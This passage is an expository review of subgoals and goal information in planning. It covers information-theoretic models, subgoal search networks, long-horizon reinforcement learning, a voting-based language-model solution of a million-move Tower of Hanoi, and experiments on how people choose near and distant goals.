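In their mathematical model, the agent's limit is how much it can change its policy in one update. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a choice between actions is

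sum over actions of p_new × log₂(p_new / p_old)

where p_old and p_new are an action's probabilities before and after the update. Suppose an agent turns left one time in ten and needs to turn left every time. Making this change at once takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the agent can change by at most 1 bit per update, it can't do this directly. But it can first move to turning left half the time, which takes 0.74 bits, and then to always turning left, which takes exactly 1 bit.

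The agent also needs a reason to make the first change. If its goal distinguishes only "always turns left" from everything else, turning left half the time is no better than turning left one time in ten. Under an intermediate goal, turning left half the time is better.

Amir and colleagues call a set of classes *telic-controllable* if the agent can reach every class through a finite number of limited updates. When it can't, their procedure changes the goal:

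1. Find a class that the agent can't reach.
2. Within that class, find the pattern of experience closest to what the agent's current policy produces.
3. Mix the two patterns, going as far toward the target as the limit allows.
4. Make a new class from patterns that the agent can't tell apart from this mixture, and rank it between the current class and the target.
5. Check again, and repeat until the agent can reach every class.

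In the numerical example, an agent starts at 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps. By default, its steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and avoid finishing between −3 and −1. It can detect which region is more likely only if the two probabilities differ by at least 0.1, and it can change its policy by at most 1 bit per time step.

In *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024), the agent can at first reach the class of policies that favour the right-hand region. Amir and colleagues report that moving the centre of that region from 2 to 2.5 puts the class out of reach. Their procedure then inserts an intermediate class, from which the agent can reach the target. The intermediate policy's steps average 1.37, with a standard deviation of 1.15.

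These figures don't fit the formula in the same papers, which implies that 30 steps averaging 1.37 would take the agent to about 41, far past the target. The example shows how the procedure works, but it is weak evidence that moving the target put it out of the agent's reach.

The example also shows a trade-off between granularity and complexity. At a threshold of 0.1, a policy counts as better only if it makes the desired region at least 10 percentage points more likely than the other region. At 0.01, one percentage point is enough, and a policy much closer to the default can achieve that. Finer goals therefore usually require smaller changes in policy, but the agent has to notice smaller differences in probability. If it estimates the probabilities by trial, it needs about a hundred times as many trials to detect a difference of 0.01 as a difference of 0.1.

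The model supports the remark about chess only by analogy. The remark is about how far ahead a player can plan, while the model limits how much an agent can change its behaviour. Either limit can make an intermediate goal useful, but an agent may have one without the other.

### Which moves to understand first

The agent in the office knows that turning left leads to the left-hand room. An agent in an unfamiliar place must also learn what its actions do, and may not be able to remember everything. In *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) asked which knowledge would help such an agent most in a tree with two levels of forks and four end points.

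The agent has two actions at each fork. One leads left with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, and otherwise they lead right. The agent has enough memory for the effects of both actions at one fork. It can learn either the first fork or one of the two at the second level. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The probabilities p₁ and p₂ are the same at every fork.
- The agent learns its goal before it acts, and all four end points are equally likely to be the goal.
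- It treats any fork it hasn't learned as if both actions led left or right with equal probability.
- If two actions seem equally good, it picks one at random.

Let δ be the absolute difference between p₁ and p₂, and let η be their average. An agent that knows the first fork reaches the correct half of the tree with probability (1 + δ)/2. It then has to guess, so its overall chance of success is (1 + δ)/4.

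An agent that knows only the left-hand fork at the second level acts at random first and reaches that fork with probability η. Its knowledge helps only if it gets there and the goal is on that side. Its chance of success is therefore (1 + ηδ)/4, which is no higher than if it knew only the first fork, because η is at most 1. The same reasoning applies to the right-hand fork. If p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.3, the agent succeeds 35 per cent of the time when it knows only the first fork, 30 per cent when it knows only one second-level fork and 25 per cent when it knows neither. The two kinds of knowledge are equally useful only if p₁ and p₂ are equal, in which case the choice of action makes no difference.

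The result is about knowing how actions work, not about knowing the goal. It favours the first fork because every journey passes through it, whatever the goal. It covers only two levels and leaves out agents that remember a few facts about several forks.

Farrell and Toyoizumi's simulations suggest when this kind of knowledge matters. Agents made 400 attempts to find a reward, which moved after the first 200. While it stayed in place, agents with little memory generally did better by remembering the moves that led to it. Just after it moved, agents that had prioritized the first fork did better, though in one set-up their advantage lasted only about 25 attempts. The agents assumed that moves they hadn't learned led to no reward, so the simulations do not directly test the proof.

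### When an early step closes off some targets

The agent in the office can wait to learn its target because nothing it does in the corridor rules out a desk. Now suppose every desk has a lock, and a rack at the start of the corridor holds eight keys, one for each desk. The agent can take only one key and can't come back for another. Signs further on still show the correct room and desk.

At the rack, an agent that knows nothing about its target has a 1 in 8 chance of taking the right key, and it can't use the later signs to correct a mistake. Knowing the room raises its chance to 1 in 4, and knowing the desk makes it certain to choose correctly. The agent now needs all 3 bits at the first step. It still needs to know the room at the junction, but this isn't new information, because it already needed to know the desk to choose the key.

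If the keys opened rooms instead of desks, the agent would need 1 bit at the rack, no new information at the junction and 2 bits inside the room. The agent must know part of the goal early if an early step can make that part unreachable.

However, knowing this part of the goal helps only if the agent can connect it with the choice it faces. Suppose that taking a key, turning and opening a desk are three steps. If an agent can see three steps ahead, learning the target at the rack raises its chance of success by 7/8, from 1/8 to 1. An agent that sees only two steps ahead doesn't foresee the locked desk, so it takes a key at random and succeeds 1 time in 8 whether or not it knows the target. It could use a local goal instead, such as "take the key with the target's number on it".

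Van Dijk and colleagues discuss a similar danger. An agent that uses as little goal information as possible tends to put off decisions, like a driver who waits until the last moment to steer into a corner. They assume that the reward reflects the risk of an accident, so a driver following the best policy turns in time. Their measure would also give 3 bits at the key rack, provided the policy accounted for the locked desks.

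*Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) points out that the measure ignores how a choice now can change the information the agent will need later. Van Dijk's thesis describes a version that adds up future needs as well. It led agents to clear obstacles out of their way, which required more sensory information at first but less afterwards.

### Keeping options open when the goal is unknown

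The rack could also hold a master key that opens all eight desks. An agent that doesn't yet know its target should take the master key, because it can then wait for the signs and still succeed every time.

Van Dijk and colleagues found a similar tendency in agents that save goal information. Such an agent prefers actions that suit many goals, so it is often still on a good path if its goal changes. They relate this to *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over the state it ends up in, which doesn't require a goal. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, define empowerment over n steps as

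E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. If actions always work as intended, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps. From the junction, it can reach eight desks in two steps, so its empowerment is 3 bits. Inside a room it can reach only four, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If its actions sometimes go wrong, its empowerment is lower because it has less control over the outcome.

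Shannon's chess evaluation function included a simpler version of empowerment, the number of legal moves. Empowerment counts the different states that a sequence of several moves can reach, so two sequences that lead to the same state count only once.

Anthony and colleagues tested whether empowerment could guide a program before anyone gave it a goal. In one experiment, the program could keep only four of the 4,096 possible six-step routes through a grid. The four it kept very often included a route through a doorway.

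In another game, a box blocked a doorway, and the program had to choose two of 256 possible four-step sequences. Anthony and colleagues expected that a person who knew a task was coming, but not which one, would start by clearing the doorway. They report that their method produced sensible behaviour in this game and in one based on Pac-Man.

The results depended on how far ahead the program looked. When it considered three further steps after the first four, 95 per cent of 1,000 runs ended in one of two positions, split almost equally between them. When it considered five further steps, 93 per cent of runs ended in a single position.

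Anthony and colleagues explain that a program with too short a horizon misses options that lie beyond it, while a horizon too long for the size of the world may make every state seem equally good. For example, in an office where the agent could walk back out of a room, it could reach all eight desks from anywhere given enough steps. Their method plans the first steps in detail and forecasts the rest more roughly, but someone still has to choose both lengths.

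Simple empowerment also ignores how useful the reachable states are. A version that counted only where the agent could stand would give an ordinary key the same value as the master key, since the agent can walk to all eight desks with either. Entering a room also reduces the number of desks within reach, so an agent that only tried to keep its empowerment high would stay at the junction even after learning which desk it wanted.

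## How far apart to set subgoals

For a planner with limited foresight, the best distance between subgoals depends partly on how much searching it takes to get from one to the next. Dividing a route at the points where the agent needs new information about its goal doesn't account for how far ahead the agent can plan.

If an agent has b options at each step and its goal is d steps away, an exhaustive search checks about b^d states. With a subgoal every k steps, the agent makes d/k short searches of about b^k states each:

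cost with subgoals ≈ (d/k) × b^k

In the nine-step tree, this gave three searches of eight end points instead of one search of 512. With three options at each step and a goal 20 steps away, the saving is much larger:

| Steps between subgoals (k) | Number of searches | States checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (final goal only) | 1 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 10 | 2 | 118,098 |
| 5 | 4 | 972 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 |
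| 1 | 20 | 60 |

Almost all of the saving comes from the first few subgoals. Moving from k = 20 to k = 5 saves about 3.5 billion checks, and moving from k = 5 to k = 1 saves another 912. An agent that can make 1,000 checks per search can manage subgoals six steps apart, and setting them closer together would save few checks.

The formula assumes that the agent already knows the subgoals, that they all lie on a route to the final goal, and that it never has to undo one to reach another. Subgoals one step apart amount to a full set of instructions, so whoever wrote them has already solved the problem. Adding subgoals also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. Suppose each intermediate subgoal is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the agent commits to all of them. It then succeeds 86 per cent of the time with k = 5, which requires three intermediate subgoals,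 but only 38 per cent of the time with k = 1, which requires 19.

### Subgoals that undo each other

In the 1980s the computer scientist Richard Korf called a set of subgoals *serializable* if an agent can achieve them in some order without ever violating one it has already achieved.

The 2×2×2 version of Rubik's Cube, which has eight corner pieces, shows how this can fail. The natural subgoals are to put each piece in its place. Suppose the four top pieces are already in place. Turning the top or bottom face keeps them together but doesn't change the order of the bottom pieces. Turning any side face moves two of the top pieces out of the layer. So the player has to break up the top layer and rebuild it to finish the puzzle, and every solution method known at the time did something like this. The standard planning technique, which removed the differences between the present state and the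 goal one at a time, didn't allow a planner to undo the top layer this way.

Korf's remedy was the *macro-operator*, a stored sequence of moves that a program treats as a single move. A macro may disturb finished pieces, but by its last move they are back in place, along with one more piece. The program must store or search the whole sequence to benefit from it. A player who looks only three turns ahead may see the top layer scrambled but not restored.

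Every turn of a Rubik's Cube is reversible, so a badly chosen subgoal only wastes time. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, a badly chosen subgoal can make the puzzle unsolvable, because the player can't pull a box and can push only one at a time. Suppose a dead-end alley, one square wide, has three marked squares at its inner end. If the player first puts boxes on the two squares nearer the entrance, the player has achieved two subgoals, but no box can reach the third square. Filling the alley from the inner end works, so these subgoals are serializable, but only in that order.

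Much of the difficulty of planning may come from goals that combine several conditions. Lipovetzky and Geffner show in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* that many standard test problems become easy if the goal is a single condition, because solving time then grows only as a low power of the problem's size. In most of the original problems, several conditions must hold at the same time, so a planner also has to find a workable order for achieving them.

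### A network that proposes subgoals

When nobody supplies the subgoals, a program can learn to propose them from solved examples. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, trained a neural network to look at one state in a solution and predict the state k steps later. For Rubik's Cube they didn't need an expert, because they could scramble a solved cube at random and read the moves backward. Their program then solves new puzzles as follows:

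1. From the states it has reached so far, it picks the one that a second network rates as closest to the solution.
2. The first network proposes a few states that should be about k steps further on.
3. The program looks for moves that lead to each proposed state, and drops the states it can't reach.
4. It adds the remaining states to its list and repeats the process until it finds a solution or uses up its budget.

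The comparison program searched in the same way but considered single moves. On Rubik's Cube it solved fewer than 10 per cent of the puzzles, while the subgoal program solved nearly all of them. On INT, a collection of mathematical inequalities to prove, the subgoal program proved 91 per cent and the single-move program 24 per cent when the proofs were 15 steps long and the budget was 100 states. Quadrupling the budget raised the single-move program to only 47 per cent.

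The cost formula explains part of this gain. Czechowski and colleagues suggest that distant subgoals also help because they are easier to compare. In Sokoban, moving one step closer to the solution raised the network's rating by 1.34 on average, but its ratings of nearby, equally distant states typically varied by 2.43, which can easily hide the effect of a single good move. For proofs, the rating fell 32 per cent of the time after one correct step but only 2 per cent of the time after four. So very close subgoals can be a poor choice, even when they are all correct, if the agent has to choose between them using rough estimates.

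Many of the proposed subgoals were wrong. On Sokoban boards small enough for true distances to be calculated, slightly more than 65 per cent of proposals were closer to the solution, 17 per cent were further away and 5 per cent made the puzzle unsolvable. Because the program searches before it moves, it can abandon a bad subgoal and return to another state on its list. An agent that had to act on each proposal immediately would not have this protection.

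### Varying the distance

Zawalski, Tyrolski and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Precise*, measured how the best distance depends on the puzzle and the budget. They also built Adaptive Subgoal Search, a program with a separate network for each of several distances. It always tries the longest distance first. When no states are left to extend with long subgoals, it extends the most promising state with shorter ones, then returns to long subgoals as soon as it finds a way forward. Another network, the verifier, quickly estimates whether a proposed subgoal is reachable, so the program needs to work out the moves only in doubtful cases.

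They tested each method on 1,000 Sokoban puzzles with four boxes:

| Method | Solved within 100 states | Solved within 5,000 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single moves | 45.9% | 82.6% |
| Subgoals 2 steps apart | 1.4% | 40.0% |
| Subgoals 4 steps apart | 8.2% | 68.1% |
| Subgoals 8 steps apart | 26.0% | 85.6% |
| Subgoals 16 steps apart | 13.7% | 60.5% |
| Adaptive (8, 4 or 2 steps) | 72.2% | 93.4% |

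Among the fixed distances, eight steps worked best at both budgets. More distant subgoals take the planner further, but the network predicts them less reliably. Nearly 90 per cent of its four-step proposals were reachable, compared with about half of its 16-step proposals.

With the smaller budget, every fixed distance did worse than single moves, whereas Czechowski and colleagues had found that subgoals did much better than single moves in Sokoban at the same nominal budget, by 79 per cent to 46. However, the two papers count the budget differently. Czechowski and colleagues left out the states between subgoals, because a search that took little compute filled them in. The later paper used a network to fill them in and counted every state that a network evaluated. Whether subgoals save work therefore depends partly on how much compute it takes to find the moves between them.

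The adaptive program used eight-step subgoals 91.8 per cent of the time, four-step subgoals 7.4 per cent and two-step subgoals 0.8 per cent. The few shorter subgoals seem to matter, because the verifier alone brought much smaller gains. Varying the distance helped most when the search budget was small. On INT, the adaptive program proved 59 per cent of the inequalities within 50 states, compared with 4 per cent for the best fixed distance. Within 1,000 states, it proved 95.7 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent. On Rubik's Cube, it solved 58.0 per cent within 400 states, compared with 28.8 per cent for the fixed distance, but within 6,000 states both methods solved about 99 per cent.

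Zawalski and colleagues also tried training a single network to choose the distance, with long subgoals in easy positions and short ones in hard positions. None of their versions beat a fixed distance. They suspect that a position's difficulty is hard to judge in advance, and that it is easier to try a long subgoal and see whether it works.

The adaptive program finds a solution, but usually not the shortest one. Its Sokoban solutions were on average 38 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and only 7 per cent were optimal. Like the earlier program, it needs solved examples to learn from and exact rules for what each move does.

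### Errors that build up over a long task

Subgoals can also help a program that learns what to do in each state and then acts without searching. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether such programs could master long tasks just by learning from more data. They use "horizon" to mean the length of the task the program has to learn, not how far ahead it searches.

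The researchers used four simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm had to move eight cubes into a given arrangement. In two others, the arm had to solve versions of Lights Out, a puzzle in which each button also switches its neighbours. In the last, a humanoid robot had to walk through a giant maze. The programs learned from recordings of aimless activity, such as pressing random buttons, with up to a billion steps for each task, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, for example by giving the programs exact positions instead of camera images.

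None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and none made any progress with the cubes. Their success rates often levelled off far below 100 per cent as the data increased. A network 35 times larger, which took eight days to train, did better on some tasks but did not master them.

Park and colleagues trace much of the problem to how these programs learn values. A program usually adjusts its estimate for one state to match the next reward plus its estimate for the following state. Any error in the later estimate passes into the earlier one, and so on back. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate for a state 4,096 steps from the goal would be off by about 41. If the program instead added up the recorded rewards over 64 steps before using its own estimate, errors would build up over only 64 updates and total 0.64.

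Park and colleagues tested this with a simulated combination lock. At each position, one of two actions moves the program forward and the other sends it back to the start. The program loses one point per step, so at the start the right action is worth only one point more than the wrong one, and a small error can hide the difference. They compared one-step and 64-step learning on locks with 256 to 4,096 positions. One-step learning deteriorated faster than 64-step learning as the locks got longer. Its estimates matched their immediate targets about as well as those of the 64-step version, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning made little difference.

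Even if the values are right, the rule that connects goals to actions is hard to learn, because the best action for reaching a distant goal may depend on the layout of the whole maze. Park and colleagues therefore split the decision between two networks. One network proposes several subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead, and the program picks the one with the highest estimated value. The other network chooses actions to reach that subgoal.

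Learning values over longer stretches improved results on many of the original tasks, with the same network size. Splitting the decision helped on a different set of tasks, and some methods achieved nothing with the cubes unless the decision was split. Only SHARSA, the researchers' own method, which combines both changes, made real progress on all four tasks. It didn't reach 100 per cent on all of them, even with a billion steps of data.

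The designer can't make the stretches as long as they like. When a program adds up rewards over 64 recorded steps, it treats the recorded behaviour as a good guide to what it could achieve in that many steps. If the behaviour wandered, the estimate is too low. Longer stretches mean fewer links that can pass on errors, but they make the program rely more on the quality of its examples.

### Reaching a subgoal in the wrong way

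An agent that aims at one subgoal at a time can reach it in a state that leaves little or no chance of reaching the next. This can happen when the subgoal specifies only part of the agent's state. For example, a car may reach the right point in a corridor but be facing the wrong way, or moving too fast to make the next turn.

Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, trained simulated agents on four tasks of this kind. In each one an expert planner supplied a feasible list of subgoals, so any failure came from how the agent pursued them. One group of agents knew only the final goal, another knew only the next subgoal, and a third knew the next two. The table gives their average success rates over 50 training runs:

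| Task | Final goal only | Next subgoal only | Next two subgoals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steer a car through a hallway | 86% | 20% | 100% |
| Roll a ball through a maze | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Move a cart while balancing a pole | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Walk a humanoid to a target | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The car moves at a constant speed and gets stuck if it hits a wall. An agent that is given only the next subgoal drives straight to it and starts to turn too late. In an earlier version of the paper, Serris and colleagues (2025) tracked such an agent's own estimate of its chances. The estimate rose toward 1 as the car approached the subgoal, then fell sharply to 0 when the car arrived with no room left to turn. Similarly, the humanoid can reach its first target with a stride so wide that it loses its balance.

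Even where the agents succeeded with one subgoal at a time, they moved inefficiently. The ball reached each subgoal at full speed and bounced off the walls, so it took 510 steps on average to finish the maze, compared with 335 when the agent was given two subgoals at a time. The cart, by contrast, slowed down before every subgoal because its training rewarded it for stopping there and keeping the pole upright.

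The remedy is to change both what the agent knows and what it learns to maximise. The agent receives a reward for each subgoal, and the task now continues after the first, so it does best by reaching the first in a state from which it can also reach the second. As soon as the agent reaches one subgoal, the planner gives it another, so it always prepares for the next two.

The agents in these experiments did worse when they prepared for more of the route, although in principle they should do at least as well. The humanoid succeeded 46 per cent of the time when it prepared for two subgoals, 18 per cent with three or four, and never when it prepared for the whole sequence. The car always reached its goals in the end, but needed about twice as much training when it prepared for the whole sequence. Serris and colleagues found that the agents' value estimates became less accurate as they took more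 subgoals into account, much as Park and colleagues found for long tasks.

Two subgoals may be too few on other routes. For example, in the Sokoban alley, where to put the first box depends on the third box. The experiments also trained every agent with the same settings, and different ones might have suited the more far-sighted agents better.

An agent can also aim at the final goal and use subgoals only to judge its progress. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022), the agent plans over a small set of subgoals, considering each only from nearby states, and uses the results to improve its value estimates for ordinary states. It then doesn't have to stop at a subgoal or pass exactly through it. Serris and colleagues note that researchers have applied this method mainly to problems with a limited set of separate actions, not to continuous movements like steering.

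### A million moves, one at a time

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the natural subgoals are to put the largest disk in place, then the second largest, and so on. They are serializable, because once each disk is in place, it never has to move again. But they are much too far apart for a planner with limited foresight. With 20 disks, reaching the first subgoal takes 524,288 moves.

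Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle by giving a language model one move at a time. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even then. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and then failed almost completely. The new system works as follows:

1. It gives the model the positions of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy, and asks for the next move and the resulting positions.
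2. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning move and the resulting positions to a fresh call of the model, which sees nothing else of the history.

Voting makes this possible. If the model gets each move right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

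1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Here k is the winning margin in votes, not the distance between subgoals. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a system without voting has almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a margin of two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and a margin of three raises it to about 99.9 per cent. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice a few moves were unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system finished without a mistake.

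Meyerson and colleagues also calculated the expected cost if each call handled m moves instead of one. Two answers would count as the same vote only if all m moves matched, so the cost would grow in proportion to 1/p^(m−1). At the same error rate and voting margin, subtasks of 1,000 moves would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and subtasks of 10,000 moves by about 22,000. As in the search formula, the growth is exponential in the length of each stretch, but here it comes from the model's mistakes rather than from the number of options to explore.

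The puzzle allows such a fine division because its solution follows a known rule. For an even number of disks, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk, and repeats. The model was given this rule (a recipe, in Simon's terms) as well as a description of the goal (a blueprint). The current positions and the previous move determine the next move, so no call has to look ahead. Each call also passes on the complete positions, which rules out the problem Serris and colleagues studied, where a planner reaches one subgoal in a state that spoils the next.

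The result therefore shows that a system can reliably carry out a very long plan, but not that it can find one. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separate these two abilities, and describe how to find good divisions automatically as an open question. Most long tasks don't come with a rule that gives the next step.

Later papers also use the puzzle. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) accepts any legal sequence of moves that ends in the right place, so a system can take a detour and still succeed. *LEAD* (2026) includes one-step division among its baseline methods and adds a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must change places. Its prompts also supply the solution strategy, so here too the model only carries out a division that people have already found.

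## People given near and distant goals

Researchers have tested whether people perform better when given near goals, mostly in lessons, business games and ordinary jobs. This is a separate question from whether people choose subgoals that save them planning, which researchers have mostly studied with puzzles. A near goal might help even if there is nothing to plan, because it makes progress easier to see and the work more rewarding.

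### Preschool children and a goal out of sight

Klahr (1984), in *Pre-schooler's solution of problems with ambiguous sub-goals*, gave 39 children aged 45 to 70 months a puzzle with a toy dog, cat and mouse. The animals stood at three corners of a square board, and the child moved them one at a time into the empty corner, along the sides or one diagonal, until each had reached its favourite food. The eight test puzzles took four to seven moves.

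These puzzles gave no clue about which animal should reach its food first. Klahr and a colleague had already found that such clues matter, using a version of the Tower of Hanoi. In their study, 81 per cent of five- and six-year-olds could reliably plan at least four moves ahead when the pieces had to end up in a stack, where the bottom piece obviously had to go first. Only 40 per cent could do so when the pieces had to end up on separate pegs.

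Klahr compared the children with a simple program:

1. If some sequence of two moves reaches the goal, make those moves.
2. Otherwise, list the legal moves, leaving out the animal that has just moved.
3. Choose one of these moves at random, then return to step 1.

Like the short-sighted agent in the nine-step tree, the program wanders until the goal comes within its search horizon. How often it succeeds depends on how many wrong turns it can take before then. It has a 1 in 2 chance of solving each of the two seven-move puzzles by a shortest route, but only a 1 in 6 chance with one of the five-move puzzles. With two attempts at each puzzle, which the children also had, these chances rise to 75 and 31 per cent. Of the 39 children, 59 per cent passed one seven-move puzzle and 69 per cent passed the other, while 33 per cent passed the five-move puzzle.

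Across all eight puzzles, the program accounted for almost 60 per cent of the variation in difficulty. A version that looked one move ahead accounted for 26 per cent, and a version that looked three moves ahead for 5 per cent. However, there were only eight puzzles, and every child did them in the same order, with the two seven-move puzzles last, so practice may have made those two easier.

The children moved a little less blindly than the program. From three moves away, they took a shortest route to the goal nearly 90 per cent of the time. They also seemed to judge unfinished positions by how many animals had reached their food, a local goal that sometimes misled them. In the hard five-move puzzle, moving the cat brought it to its fish but led away from the shortest solution, and children moved the cat in 66 per cent of trials. In another puzzle, the dog had to leave its bone for a while,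 but children moved the cat instead in 65 per cent of trials.

### Where people put subgoals

Someone who needs to walk from work to an unfamiliar post office could plan the whole route, or could first head for a café they know well and plan from there. Going by the café may take a few more steps but require less thought. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, made this trade-off into a model. For each stretch of a journey, it adds two costs:

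cost of a stretch = steps walked + steps of computation needed to plan it

The best subgoals give the lowest total, averaged over all the journeys a person might have to make. The earlier formula for evenly spaced subgoals counted only the search, while this one also counts detours.

The model's choice of subgoals depends on how the person searches. Someone who looks one step deep, then two, then three, until they find the goal can save work by aiming for the midpoint first. Someone who wanders at random does worse with a midpoint, because they might otherwise reach the final goal without passing through it.

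To test the model, Correa and colleagues listed all 11,117 ways of linking eight locations into a connected network and picked 30 at random. They analysed the answers of 806 people, each of whom learned one network by making journeys through it. The screen showed the locations in random order around a circle, and during a journey it showed only the links from the current location. The researchers then gave each person a start and a destination and asked for a place to visit along the way. Later they asked which place, if any, the person would set as a subgoal.

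They compared their model with two others. In a 2014 model by Solway and colleagues, people divide a network so that they can describe their best routes as briefly as possible. In a 2020 model by Tomov and colleagues, people look for clusters of closely linked places. The table gives a statistic for how much better each model predicted the answers than random choice did. Higher numbers mean better predictions.

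| Account | Place to visit on the way | Subgoal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose places that lie on many shortest routes | 4,666 | 5,598 |
| Save planning, with a search that deepens step by step | 3,941 | 5,183 |
| Save planning, with a search outward in all directions | 3,403 | 4,413 |
| Describe routes briefly (Solway and colleagues) | 3,073 | 3,930 |
| Find clusters (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,056 | 3,679 |
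| Save planning, with random wandering | 1,822 | 687 |

With a systematic search, the planning-cost model fit people's answers better than both rival models, but a simple rule of thumb fit them better still. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this rule to approximate the model's full calculation. That is plausible, because the rule and the best version of the model usually pick the same places. But people who thought of well-connected places first would give the same answers, whether or not they were trying to save effort.

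The answers were also only loosely related to how people had travelled. When several routes were equally short, people took one through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent by chance. The experiment supports the idea that people choose subgoals that make planning easier. But it had only eight locations, and many participants could probably have planned whole journeys, so it does not test what happens when the final goal is too far ahead to plan for.

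### Looking past the next subgoal

In *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which participants could not reverse a poor choice of subgoal, unlike a traveller, who can turn round. Participants filled the outline of a tower with virtual blocks, each two or three squares long, and could not move a block after placing it. One badly placed block could leave a gap that no other block would fit.

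A subgoal in this task is a rectangular part of the outline to fill next. Binder and colleagues scored each subgoal as

U = P − λC

where P is the share of the tower it completes, C is the number of positions a search program examines to work out how to build it, and λ sets how much planning effort counts against progress. To check that C measured something real, they timed 80 people as they planned. People generally took longer over the subgoals that needed more search, with a rank correlation of 0.56.

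The researchers then simulated three strategies on 500 towers:

- A short-sighted planner chose the best next subgoal. On 68 per cent of the towers, it completed a subgoal that made the rest impossible.
- A planner that considered the next two subgoals together reached a dead end on 17 per cent. It had to consider about 1,141 possible subgoals on average, compared with 111 for the short-sighted planner.
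- A third planner compared complete sequences of up to three subgoals before it started, and chose the one with the lowest total search cost.

On the towers that all three could finish, working out where to put the blocks meant considering an average of 13.6, 9.0 and 8.6 positions respectively. Nearly all of the possible saving came from looking at one more subgoal, and simulated agents similarly did well when they prepared for two subgoals at a time. But finding good subgoals also took a lot of computation.

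Binder and colleagues first showed 79 participants pairs of equally large subgoals and asked which would be easier to complete quickly. The participants chose the easier one 73 per cent of the time and took less than seven seconds on average. Earlier participants had needed about ten seconds to plan just one of these subgoals, so people can apparently estimate how difficult a subgoal is without solving it.

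Next, two groups of 100 people chose between subgoals that were about equally large and hard but differed in how hard they left the rest of the tower to build. The short-sighted model predicted the first group's choices slightly better than chance and the second group's no better than chance. Models that included how hard later subgoals would be did better in both groups. About a quarter of the participants reported that they rarely or never thought about later subgoals, and for them neither kind of model was reliably better.

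People can therefore consider how a subgoal will affect the rest of a task. It is harder to tell how much weight they give this, because the researchers deliberately removed most of the difference in immediate difficulty between subgoals. Someone who cares mainly about the next subgoal might still consider later effort when the options are about equally hard to reach.

In other tasks people seem to plan only a short way ahead. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit* (Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues, 2020), participants managed a simulated farm by adjusting nutrients, herbicides and pesticides until the fields reached a target state. The best strategy spreads the changes over all the rounds. People were much less efficient than this, and models with limited planning or attention described them better. In the simplest of these models, the player looks one round ahead and makes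 whatever change brings the farm closest to the target. A distant final goal can guide even this player, who can measure the distance to the target in every round, whereas a beginner at chess can't measure the distance to checkmate.

### Near goals in subtraction lessons

Bandura and Schunk (1981), in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, worked with 40 children, aged seven to ten, who were very weak at subtraction and had little interest in it. Two-thirds of them could solve at most one of 25 test problems. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of ten:

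- For the near-goal group, an experimenter suggested finishing at least six pages of lessons in each session.
- For the distant-goal group, the suggestion was to finish all 42 pages by the end of the seventh session.
- The no-goal group heard only that they should try to complete as many pages as possible.
- The last group took the tests but had no lessons.

The children worked alone for 30 minutes a day, and the researchers tested them after four sessions.

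| Group | Minutes per lesson | Material completed | Accurate judgements of own ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near goal | 21 | 74% | 80% |
| Distant goal | 29 | 55% | 54% |
| No goal | 30 | 53% | 51% |
| No lessons | – | – | 60% |

The last column shows how often children correctly judged whether they could solve a type of problem. Most of their mistakes were overestimates.

All three groups that had lessons improved at subtraction, but the near-goal group did better on the test than any other. They were also the most confident that they could solve the problems. The next day, the children could choose between subtraction and copying symbols. Ninety per cent of the near-goal group did some subtraction, compared with about 40 per cent of the other children. The distant goal had no clear advantage over no goal in skill, confidence or interest.

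These results are uncertain because each group had only ten children. The difference in pace between the near and distant groups is not statistically significant by the usual standard, though the difference in skill is. The experimenter also repeated the suggestion of near goals at the second session, but Bandura and Schunk mention no such reminder for the distant goal. The near-goal group had covered more lessons by the time of the test, which may explain some of their extra skill and confidence.

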